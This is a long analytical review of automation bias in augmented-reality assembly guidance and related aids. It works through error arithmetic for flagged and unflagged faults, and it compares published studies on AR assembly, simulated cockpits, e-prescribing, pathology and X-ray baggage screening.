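In the original example, suppose each flaggable error does 1 unit of harm and each unflagged error does w units. The total harm is 30 + 10w without guidance and 3.75 + 20w with guidance and less checking, so guidance increases the total when w is greater than 2.625. If a loose screw does five times as much harm as a missing one, the total rises from 80 to 103.75, about 30%, while the number of errors falls by 41%. If workers checked as much as before, guidance would reduce the total harm for any w.

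The two variations can be combined. If unaided workers catch 70% of flaggable errors and only 30% of the others, a fall in h₁ to 0.2 lets few additional unflagged errors escape, so guidance raises the total cost only when w is above 7.5.

The weights depend on the product and the joint. VDI/VDE's *Minimum requirements for application of fastening systems and tools* (2015), a guideline from two German engineering associations, divides screw joints into three categories: those whose failure could endanger life and limb or the environment, those whose failure could cause a malfunction or shutdown, and those that are non-critical. A single cause can produce faults of different severity. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V550*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a software error in the carts that assembly plants used for torque repairs. According to the filing, the vehicle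 could become less stable in aggressive driving if the affected joint holds a Maverick pickup's front strut, and a fire cannot be ruled out if it holds the air-conditioning line on an F-150.

### What a detector's log leaves out

A detector's log contains only the errors that the detector flagged. In the example with less checking, the log would list 75 errors, of which workers fixed 71.25, leaving 3.75, but 23.75 errors actually escaped. The log's figure for remaining errors, N₁q(1 − f), does not include h₁, so it would be the same whether workers caught 60% of unflagged errors or none.

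This can distort a comparison of results before and after a factory introduces guidance. If engineers counted 40 escaped errors in a full inspection beforehand and took the 3.75 from the log afterwards, they would report a fall of 91%, although escaped errors had actually fallen by 16.25, or 41%. The 71.25 corrections also exaggerate the benefit, because unaided workers would have fixed 45 of the 75 flagged errors anyway.

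A worse detector could even make the log look better. If the flag rate dropped from 0.75 to 0.5, the number of remaining errors in the log would fall from 3.75 to 2.5. But with h₁ still at 0.2, 42.5 errors would escape in total, more than without guidance.

A log that records only what happened after a warning omits what happened when there was no warning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes two closely related forms of this problem from other fields. Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Verification bias arises in medicine when only some patients, chosen in part because of an earlier result, get the definitive test.

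Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe a factory process in which an optical inspection machine checks soldered circuit boards and sends those it judges defective to a person. The rest move on to the next process step. The resulting dataset has two labels, "defect" and "false call", and no label for a defect that the machine passed. They test software that screens out false calls before they reach the person, and set a target of wrongly dismissing no more than 1% of the defects the machine flagged. The software could meet this target no matter how many defects the machine missed.

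Some unflagged errors may enter a factory's records only after a customer has the product. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V444* concerns steering-arm fasteners that dealers were to inspect and tighten to specification. It links field reports and warranty claims to seven vehicles built between February and July 2025.

Checking some of the unflagged work would reveal errors sooner. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes software that selects suspicious images of detector parts for a person to inspect. The team also gave inspectors 10% of the images that the software classified as normal, partly because people who saw only suspicious images would tend to approve its selections. When people labelled all 5,030 images from fifteen later scans, they found anomalies that the software had missed, including two of a new kind. At the bracket station,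 rechecking unflagged units would require a torque wrench.

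## What error reductions have been measured, and which errors were counted?

An early and much-cited study of AR assembly guidance found an 82% lower error rate using fixed instructions and no detector. Tang, Owen and colleagues first reported the result in *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* (2002). Their fuller account, *Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly* (2003), compares three-dimensional instructions aligned with the parts to a printed manual, instructions on a monitor and instructions in a headset.

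The overlay was particularly good at reducing cumulative errors, which are caused by an earlier assembly mistake. The 82% reduction in errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people made 82% fewer independent mistakes. If one misplaced part puts four later parts in the wrong place, preventing the first mistake removes five errors from the count.

When no system checks the work, no errors are flagged, and the errors left at the end are those people made minus those they corrected. An 82% reduction could then happen in more than one way. Suppose people without the overlay make 100 errors and correct 60, leaving 40. With the overlay, about seven errors would remain if people made 18 and still corrected 60% of them, or if they made only 10 and corrected 28%. The total is the same in both cases, so a large fall in people's own checking could go unnoticed. Tang and colleagues also measured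 lower mental effort with the overlay and suggest that the system had taken over some of the mental work, which would fit either case.

### When clearer guidance raises errors

Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) report the strongest contrary result in *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*. They asked 29 people to build a Lego car in 63 steps, as fast as possible. Everyone wore a HoloLens 2 headset that displayed a virtual screen with instructions based on Lego's manual. Nine people saw only this screen. Ten also saw arrows pointing to the next part and holograms where it should go. The other ten had the same graphics, but the software hid them when a hand came within 10 centimetres.

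The group whose graphics disappeared finished 240 seconds (31%) sooner than the screen-only group but averaged 2.4 mistakes, compared with 0.5. Graphics that stayed in view cut the time by only about 2%, and mistakes still rose significantly. A researcher in the room counted the mistakes, and no software checked the build.

Pietschmann and colleagues consider several explanations. The graphics sometimes hid the place where a part should go. They may also have been misaligned by about half a centimetre, and small Lego parts can still fit together in slightly wrong positions. The team favours the explanation that people with only the screen had to work out each placement themselves, and checked it as they did so. People with the graphics increasingly relied on them and stopped looking back at the instructions.

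That account is very close to saying that people did less checking of their own, but the mistake totals cannot confirm it, because misaligned graphics would also raise errors only in the groups that had graphics. Counting the placements that people corrected would help distinguish the two explanations. The result is also unusual. Pietschmann and colleagues cite one earlier HoloLens experiment with more placement errors, and several AR studies that found fewer errors or no change.

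### Repair and factory work

Any early improvement from AR may not last. In *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025), apprentices at a training centre in Zaragoza repaired a damaged car windscreen, then a second one four weeks later. Eleven followed step-by-step text in a headset, and twelve followed the same text on a smartphone. Apprentices in both groups tapped to move to the next step, and no sensor tracked the repair. An expert scored each finished repair out of 25 using a standard checklist.

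| Group | Quality, first repair | Quality, second repair | Minutes, first repair | Minutes, second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 19.2 | 16.6 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| Smartphone | 15.9 | 19.3 | 47.9 | 40.1 |

The headset group's lead in the first round was statistically significant, but its deficit in the second was not, so there is good evidence that the advantage disappeared but only weak evidence that it reversed. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that the headset users gave up quality to work faster. In the second round, those who took longer did tend to score higher, although the association was weak.

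Having an expert inspect the finished repair is a better measure than a system's log because the expert can find faults that no app would flag. An inspection could reveal a drop in quality, but it doesn't count faults that apprentices noticed and fixed along the way, so it can't show whether they had become worse at catching faults. The expert also handed out the headsets, and so knew which apprentices had used them.

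In *Impact and Limitations of AR-Based Guidance for Assembly Workers*, Dreesbach, Beinke and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual face-to-face training for an assembly process in a German factory with AR guidance. They recorded the workers' errors and found that 25% of the workers could not finish without extra help. This isn't an error reduction, because there is no matching figure for workers who had the usual training. The figure also mostly reflects errors that workers notice because they can't continue, such as when the next part doesn't fit. It is weak evidence about errors that let the work continue, such as a loose screw.

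The setting can change the error count too. In *Should I Evaluate My Augmented Reality System in an Industrial Environment?*, Zhang, Albers and colleagues (2024) tested 32 manufacturing apprentices in a classroom and an industrial workshop. The apprentices worked faster and made fewer errors in the workshop, although they had expected to do better in the classroom. They used AR guidance in both settings, so the comparison can't show whether AR reduced errors or affected how well people caught them. The difference between settings is still a good reason not to apply a laboratory's error rate directly to a factory.

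### Guidance that senses the work

Some systems use a detector to place the overlay but don't check what the person does. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (Li, Kreimeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such system with 29 scrub nurses during simulated knee surgery. Five cameras, including one on the headset, located the instruments, and the headset marked which ones to pick and animated their assembly. The nurses moved between assembly steps using their gaze and a foot pedal. Compared with a paper manual, AR cut the time by 21.3% (4.76 minutes), but error rates did not differ significantly.

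This trial had a detector but no error warnings, so again every error was unflagged. The overall error rate could show a large net effect, but it would not show that people were checking less if a drop in initial errors offset the effect. The overlay also looked more certain than the detection behind it, because the software assumed that any instrument it couldn't find on the table was still in its tray.

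A bolt-tightening experiment comes closer to the bracket example. In *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025) had 34 laboratory staff tighten screws on two metal parts, once with paper instructions and once with an AR headset, using the same electronic torque wrench both times. The headset tracked the wrench, selected the torque setting for each screw, enforced the planned order, and displayed a green cylinder over a screw once the wrench had reached the required torque.

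Of the 34 participants, 23 made at least one error with paper instructions, and none did with AR. Supervisors checked which screws each person had tightened, and the team later reviewed the videos. The comparison covers only three kinds of error, all of which the AR system was designed to prevent: tightening in the wrong order (47% of participants with paper instructions), tightening the wrong screw (29%) and forgetting to change the torque setting (9%). The team also excluded data affected by application crashes or large shifts of the headset, so the AR result does not cover errors made when the guidance failed.

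The comparison does not cover how well people tightened the screws. Fau and colleagues observed that participants paid closer attention to torque when they used paper. With AR, tracking problems led some people to retighten screws, sometimes too far. The green cylinder showed that a screw had reached at least the minimum torque, so it did not warn them when a screw was too tight.

Less attention to torque could be a sign of reliance on the green cylinder, but a simpler explanation is that the torque reading reached the headset late and people had to divide their attention between it and the lights on the wrench. Everyone used both methods and the team had torque readings from both, so it could have published a count of over-tightened screws under each. That count would have shown whether this unflagged error became more common with AR.

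Two other systems have promising but less detailed results. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) describes a wearable assistant that detects parts. None of its nine users made a critical assembly error under its guidance. With so few users, the true share who would make one could still be as high as about one in three, and the result doesn't cover lesser errors. *TanCRAFT* (2026) predicts where a person is about to place a piece and intervenes before an incompatible placement. It significantly reduced the number of mistakes in a trial where 20 people each used it and the alternatives. This supports using software to prevent the errors it can predict. With either system, total errors could be low even if users became worse at catching the errors that the software missed.

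### Error messages from a hidden person

Trials that combine AR instructions with real error detection are rare. Kyaw and colleagues note that developers have mostly used such detection for quality control with fixed cameras, without AR instructions. Two teams had a hidden researcher act as the detector instead of building one. In both experiments, people assembled a 3D-printed toy truck from projected instructions. Half of them also received an error message whenever the researcher saw a mistake on camera.

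Markus, Daling and colleagues (2024) tested 12 students and university employees in the first experiment of *Error Communication in Manual Assembly Through a Projection-Based Assistance System*. The six who received error messages made 3.83 errors on average, while the six who did not made 2.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Assembly times were also similar, at 8.9 and 8.5 minutes respectively.

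These averages include errors that people went on to correct. A message that appears after a mistake can't prevent it, so the message could be very useful without changing the count. Errors still present in the finished truck would have been a better measure. Even that count might have shown little, because Markus and colleagues explain that workers could easily notice an error themselves by one of the next steps, and that every step was reversible.

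Rodríguez-Gasca, Queiroz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Feedback in Manual Assembly Assistance Systems*, repeated the experiment in Brazil with another 12 people. Those with error messages averaged 3.0 errors, and those without averaged 3.5. The team reports that the messages saved an average of 52 seconds, but the paper's table implies 340. Three people gave up before finishing, two of them in the group without messages.

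This study is more informative about the kinds of error. The team had prepared messages for seven predicted errors and a generic message for anything else, and a research assistant recorded the type of every error. Adding up the individual results gives these totals:

| Group | Predicted errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| With messages | 12 | 6 | 18 |

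A real detector built for the seven predicted errors would have covered at most 5 of the 21 errors (24%) in the group without messages and at most 12 of 18 (67%) in the group with messages, so its flag rate could have differed greatly between the groups. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of messages, because two people who later gave up made 12 of the 16 unpredicted errors in the group without messages. But it shows that a list of expected errors can miss most of the errors a group makes, even when the task involves only a toy truck.

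Neither experiment could show whether participants became worse at catching unflagged errors. The hidden researcher was supposed to flag every error, including unpredicted ones, so the only unflagged errors were those the researcher overlooked. To test how people respond to a detector's misses, the researcher would have had to leave some errors unflagged on purpose.

### When the system counts the errors

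The trial at Fraunhofer Italia used a working detector. Delphin and colleagues recorded 70 valid trials by eight employees with no assembly experience. As the number of trials differed between conditions, the failed stages are easier to compare as averages:

| Guidance | Trials | Failed stages | Failed stages per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 21 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Reduced | 22 | 9 | 0.41 |
| "None" | 27 | 9 | 0.33 |

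The averages were worse with full guidance, but the team's statistical analysis showed no evidence of a difference between conditions. The trial recorded only 29 failures among eight people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

These counts come from the software's own decisions, and the display showed its verdicts in every condition, so the trial could not have shown whether participants caught fewer of the errors the software did not flag. The experimenters also intervened about once every two stages in every condition, to clarify instructions, correct participants or advance the system after a missed event. When an experimenter corrected a participant, it was no longer possible to see whether the participant would have found the error.

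Full guidance did improve one measure, the smoothness of participants' hand movements, which had fewer brief stops than under reduced or no guidance. This could be a benefit, but the measure does not count errors.

Delphin and colleagues have released 69 recordings from the trial. Independent reviewers could label the visible errors in them and compare those labels with the software's decisions. This would show how many visible errors the software did not flag and how many of those the participants corrected. It would not allow a comparison with people who had no detector.

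### Flagged and unflagged errors counted separately

Of these studies, Ye and colleagues' evaluation of the AR assistant RegulAR comes closest to separating flagged and unflagged errors. Judging by its recall figures, RegulAR flagged about 88 of 109 scored errors and missed about 21. These figures measure how well the software recognised errors. Estimating automation bias would also require knowing how many of the 21 missed errors participants noticed and corrected unprompted, and how many similar errors they would have caught without an assistant.

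The user study could not provide that second number because it compared RegulAR with another AI assistant that also monitored the work. Participants rated their confidence higher with RegulAR (5.33 out of 7, against 4.25), and some said they worried less about making mistakes. Greater confidence may have been reasonable, since RegulAR recognised errors better than the other assistant. It could also make people less likely to look for the roughly one-fifth of errors that RegulAR missed, but the ratings do not measure whether that happened.

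Late warnings also complicate the count. Six of the 12 participants said that RegulAR was slow to recognise what they were doing, and some of its interventions came too late. If someone notices a mistake a few seconds before the warning appears, the log records a flagged error even though the person caught it alone. A study of how often people catch their own mistakes would have to record whether they noticed each one before the warning appeared.

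In their pen-assembly trial, Humphries and colleagues counted the errors that people noticed themselves. None of the results above gives the equivalent figure for errors that a working detector failed to flag.

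## What does automation-bias research predict when an aid stays silent?

In laboratory experiments on older kinds of aid, researchers chose in advance which problems the aid would leave out, then compared how often people with and without the aid noticed them. The AR trials do not provide this comparison.

### Silent events in a simulated cockpit

In Skitka's first experiment, students on simulated flights used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone, a reset button when three gauges did so together, and a coloured button when their aircraft passed a marker on the map. The monitor failed to announce six events, two of each type.

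The students missed 41% of these events with the monitor and 3% without it. The scoring was lenient because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event, so a miss meant that the student did nothing.

The discussion in Skitka's report to NASA gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which doesn't match the average of 2.44 misses out of six (41%). The 41% miss rate is probably right, because it also appears in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the version that Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The 65% may be the commission error rate, given by mistake, since students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%.

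Both groups had the same gauges, the same joystick task and the same six events, so neither a busy screen nor hard-to-see events can explain the difference. On average, the students with the monitor underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

In Skitka's second experiment, all 144 students had the monitor and worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify its directives, some that they must, and some also had a lesson on omission and commission errors. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the monitor did not announce, and none of these measures made a significant difference. The lesson reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training.

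A likely reason for the contrast is that a wrong directive gives people something to check at a particular moment. When the monitor missed an event, no directive appeared, so the reminder to verify didn't appear either. But this experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the 1.85 misses were due to the monitor.

### Alerts that failed to appear in prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students, who each prescribed for nine simulated patients. This task is a little closer to assembly, because the students had to judge whether each item was right. Every patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for them. In a third of the cases, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third, it gave a correct alert about the unsafe medicine. In the rest, it gave no alert about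 the unsafe medicine but gave a false one about a safe medicine. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could consult a reliable drug reference at any time.

| Alerts | Cases where students missed the unsafe medicine | All prescribing errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 320 |
| Correct | 8.3% | 132 |
| Missing, with a false alert about another medicine | 77.8% | 597 |

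Lyell and colleagues report that correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% and that students missed 28.7% more errors when alerts failed to appear. These figures count different errors and use different scales. The 58.8% is a relative fall in all prescribing errors, from 320 to 132, including slips such as copying a dose wrongly. The 28.7% covers only missed unsafe medicines and is a rise in percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%, which is a relative increase of 58%. In percentage points, correct alerts lowered the share of unsafe medicines that students missed by 40.8, and absent alerts raised it by 28.7.

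The rise may not be due to silence alone, because every case with a missing alert also had a false one. After dealing with the false alert, a student may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The same could happen at the bracket station if the overlay wrongly marked one hole as empty while the screw beside it was loose. The cockpit experiment avoids this problem because its unannounced events were separate from its wrong directives.

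The students' own catch rate fell from about 51% to 22%. They also acted correctly on about 92% of the correct alerts. Under the earlier condition for net harm, such an aid would reduce missed errors overall if it flagged more than about 41% of errors. That calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts, which was large. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases where the software wrongly warned against it.

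### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Wickens and Colcombe use his terms in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, where compliance is what people do when the alarm sounds and reliance is what they do when it is silent. A worker who refits a screw because of a red ring is complying, while one who moves on because there is no red ring is relying, and so passes any loose screw the detector missed.

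The two should depend on different properties of the aid. Someone deciding whether to comply needs to know how many alarms are true, and someone deciding whether to rely needs to know how many silences hide a problem. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and a traffic display with an alarm for aircraft on a collision course. The alarm was right 75% of the time in both of their experiments, but its threshold was lower in the second, so it missed fewer conflicts and gave more false alarms. The counts for the simple on-off alarm show what changed:

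| Threshold | Alarms that were true | Silences that hid a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36 of 46 (78%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Low | 42 of 58 (72%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |

With the low threshold, the pilots complied less but did better on the tracking task. The theory predicts this, because a pilot who can count on hearing about most conflicts has less need to watch the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that aids prone to misses harm performance and that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms.

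False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, which could by itself explain why people react to them differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people monitoring simulated drones. Compliance was still higher when the aid was prone to misses, and reliance was still higher when it was prone to false alarms, although trust fell by a similar amount with both. People apparently respond to the kind of error an aid makes as well as to how noticeable it is.

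In a factory, a worker would notice the detector's false alarms more easily than its misses. If a red ring appears around a hole that already has a screw in it, the worker sees the error at once. But the worker may never find out about a loose screw under a green mark, which makes it much harder to learn from experience to rely on green marks less.

Reliance and compliance may not be fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* whether false alarms are worse than misses. Their later experiments found that misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance. If that holds at the bracket station, a worker who sees several false red rings may start to doubt the green marks too and test more screws. The extra testing would be a side benefit of false alarms, but the worker would also ignore more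 warnings.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account explains why people might come to trust a reliable aid's silence. If an aid is usually right, they can look elsewhere without any bad result, so they do it more often. When the aid eventually misses something, their attention is on another task.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and monitored the aircraft's condition. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between reliance and compliance.

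Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A video of the bench would therefore show when a worker doesn't test a screw, but not when a worker feels it turn slightly and lets it pass because the mark is green.

People's memories of what they checked may not help much either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in cockpits with computer displays. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were not there. Aviation Today describes a similar gap between what pilots said and did. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, yet they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough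 to diagnose a fire. A worker who sincerely reports testing every screw could be mistaken in the same way.

### Reliability, workload, time pressure and experience

More reliable aids tend to increase automation bias, according to earlier research cited by Lyell and colleagues. They warn that better prescribing software could reduce errors overall while leaving clinicians less able to notice when it fails. This supports the earlier example in which a detector upgrade led workers to check less, but it doesn't show how much less they would check.

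An unreliable aid doesn't necessarily keep people alert. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. In the first cockpit experiment, though, students who thought the monitor gave more wrong directives tended to make fewer errors. Suspicion may have protected them, or those who checked more may have discovered more of the monitor's faults.

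Researchers have usually linked automation bias to having several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues found it with a single task, and neither interruptions nor longer, more complex cases made it worse. This is only weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because the complex cases were barely harder than the simple ones. Students without alerts missed 48.3% of the unsafe medicines in the complex cases and 45.8% in the simple ones. The interruptions were also easy to recover from, because partly completed orders stayed on the screen. The bracket worker has to handle parts, tools and instructions, so the prediction for assembly is much the same whichever view is right.

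Time pressure may affect how bad the errors are more than how often people make them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with estimates from a neural network. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The network was a working system that improved the experts' performance overall, although only about half of its results on these images were highly accurate.

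Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in DNA testing, but the network's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of aided estimates. It was no more frequent under a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Of the other studies they review, some found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less.

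The 7% is a share of a total that includes all the images on which the network was right, so it does not measure how often experts followed a wrong estimate. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the network. An expert who estimated 26% one week and 24% two weeks later would cross the threshold without any advice, and the experiment had no second unaided round to show how often that happened. Because the network always produced a number, the experiment is more relevant to a false green mark than to a missing warning.

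Experience has an inconsistent effect. The pathologists with more years in the field depended less on the network, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But the airline pilots who shut down an engine were professionals, and a later study by Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The findings may differ because "experience" can mean experience with the task or with the aid. Years of fitting brackets may help a worker recognise a loose screw by feel, while years with a dependable overlay give them a long record of green marks that seemed to be right.

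Feeling accountable may also matter. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable for their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The link came from an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

### More automation and worse failures

The degree of automation is how much of a task an automated system takes over. At the bracket station, an overlay that only outlines the four holes would have a low degree of automation. The degree would be higher if the overlay identified an empty hole, and higher still if it told the worker which screw to put there. It would be highest if a powered screwdriver fitted and tightened the screw itself.

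Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but performance suffers more when the automation fails. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

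The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. On average, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 after a failure, though only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure. When the automation went from describing a situation to recommending an action, the correlation after a failure was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on just two experiments. If that result holds, workers would perform worse after a failure with an AR overlay that shows the next step, which is a recommendation, than with one that only describes the situation.

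The kind of failure also matters. In these comparisons, the automation broke down completely and people had to take over by hand. At the bracket station, the overlay keeps working when it fails to flag a loose screw, so the worker gets no sign that there is anything to take over. The meta-analysis counted omission errors under situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. The average correlation for situation awareness was weaker, at −0.29, and its direction varied across the individual experiments.

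Nearly all of this evidence comes from simplified tasks, mostly done by students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Contrary to expectations, more automation neither reduced workload nor worsened performance after a failure, and situation awareness improved.

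Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in that experiment never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and in its test of situation awareness, operators had to say which readings were important, not what the current readings were. With eight crews in each order of conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

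Jamieson and Skraaning still held their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In a separate reply to another researcher, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor guide to complex systems.

The objection about the valve is persuasive, since an aid that works can't show what happens when an aid fails. But evidence from professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work. The argument about complexity is weaker for assembly, because a bench where one person fits brackets is much simpler than a reactor control room. It is reasonable to expect the trade-off in assembly, but the direct comparisons between aided and unaided people are better evidence.

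### When checking less makes sense

A worker who stops looking for errors that a good detector already finds may be using time well. Alberdi and colleagues write of "apparent" over-reliance, and the qualification is fair because a missed error doesn't show that it was unreasonable to spend so little effort looking.

Checking is worth the effort when

p × v × L > c,

where p is the probability that an error is present, v is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that testing four screws takes 12 seconds and costs 12 cents, that the test always works, and that one bracket in 50 has a loose screw. If a loose screw causes a $5 repair, the test saves 10 cents per bracket on average and isn't worth doing. If it causes $500 of damage, the test saves $10 and is well worth it.

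A warning system should change p, but only for errors it can flag. If a detector has a recall of r and gives no false alarms, the probability of an error after no warning is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

Suppose one bracket in 50 has a missing screw and one in 50 has a loose screw. The detector's recall is 95% for missing screws and zero for loose ones. When it gives no warning, the chance of a missing screw falls to about one in 1,000, but the chance of a loose screw stays at one in 50. A worker who understood this would stop counting screws but keep testing whether they were tight. If workers stop both checks, limited attention alone doesn't justify it.

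They may have been misinformed, however. A worker who believes that the green mark covers tightness is acting reasonably on a correctable false belief. To separate this from bias, an experimenter could tell workers plainly that the detector can't judge tightness, then vary how long the test takes and how serious the consequences of a loose screw are. Misinformed workers would start checking again after the explanation, and would check more when the stakes were higher. If workers still rarely checked even when the test was quick and a loose screw had serious consequences, bias would be the better explanation.

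The cockpit results partly support both sides. The students with the monitor made more correct responses overall, so depending on it served them better than having no monitor. But if they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have done better at that task, and there was no significant difference. They also didn't report putting in less effort, so they seem to have become less vigilant without gaining much from it.

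Skitka told the students that the monitor could miss events, and in the second experiment, telling people about omission errors didn't reduce those errors. The result looks like bias, though the students could not know which events the monitor would miss, so they would have had to watch everything. The bracket worker's problem is narrower because the detector never checks tightness, and one extra test would cover that gap.

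Neither experiment specified how bad a missed event would be, so it is impossible to work out how much checking would have been sensible. In the prescribing study, the patients were simulated and the students received two cinema vouchers for taking part. In a factory, the consequences are real, but they fall on different people. The worker loses the 12 seconds, perhaps under pressure to keep up with the line, while a loose screw mostly harms the customer or manufacturer. Skipping the test could therefore make sense for the worker but be bad for the factory.

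### Predictions for the bracket worker

Automation-bias research mainly predicts that workers will find fewer loose screws with the detector running than with fixed instructions. In the two experiments with an unaided comparison, the cockpit students' own catch rate fell to about 61% of its unaided level, and the prescribing students' to about 44%. As a rough guide, a bracket worker who catches 60% of errors unaided would catch about 37% or 26% with the same relative falls.

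In the earlier example, 16 or 18 of the batch's 25 unflagged errors would then escape, instead of 10. Total escapes would be about 20 or 22, still far fewer than the 40 without guidance. These figures only illustrate the possible scale, because neither group of students was assembling anything.

Other predictions have less support:

| Change at the bracket station | Predicted effect | Strength of the evidence |
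|---|---|---|
| The detector gets better at finding missing screws | Workers find fewer loose screws | Moderate |
| The overlay gives more false warnings about missing screws | Workers ignore more warnings, and may find more loose screws | Moderate for warnings, weak for loose screws |
| The overlay shows the next action as well as the state of the holes | Workers find fewer loose screws | Disputed |
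| The line runs faster | Workers depend more on green marks | Mixed |
| A reminder to verify appears beside each instruction | Little change in loose screws found | Weak, from one student experiment |
| A second worker shares the station | Little change in how many the pair find | Weak, from the same experiment |

If workers with the detector found as many seeded loose screws as similar workers with fixed instructions, in a trial large enough to detect a realistic difference, that would be good evidence against the main prediction for this task.

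The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the evidence from aviation and monitoring comes from systems that were not AI. In the cockpit and prescribing experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the aid would be wrong. The pathology study used a working neural network, but the network gave an estimate for every image, so the experts never had to interpret silence.

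## What happens when an aid marks where to look?

When an overlay puts a red ring around an empty hole, it also draws the worker's eyes there. People who inspect X-ray images face a similar situation when software marks suspicious areas, because they still have to find whatever the software missed. Most of the experiments below come from airport security and breast screening, and none come from a factory.

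An aid that marks where to look could make people miss a target in two ways. The first is a miscue, a mark in the wrong place when there is a target elsewhere, which may draw attention away from the target. At the bracket station, a red ring around a good screw would be a miscue if the screw beside it was loose. The second is an image with no marks, which may lead people to stop searching too soon.

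### Marks in the wrong place

For *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 realistic colour X-rays of cabin baggage. The images included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, at most one per bag. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. It was not built to find guns or knives.

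The detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs for every screener. It also drew 32 wrong marks, and only their placement differed between the three groups:

| Group | Wrong marks on harmless bags | Wrong marks on bags with a gun or knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 90% |

Of the three groups of screeners, the false-alarm group found the most knives, and knife detection varied by about eight percentage points between groups. The groups differed less on guns, which are easier to see. The experiment isolates the effect of a wrong mark better than the prescribing study, where every missing alert came with a false one. The airport detector didn't cover knives in any group, so its coverage can't explain why some groups missed more of them.

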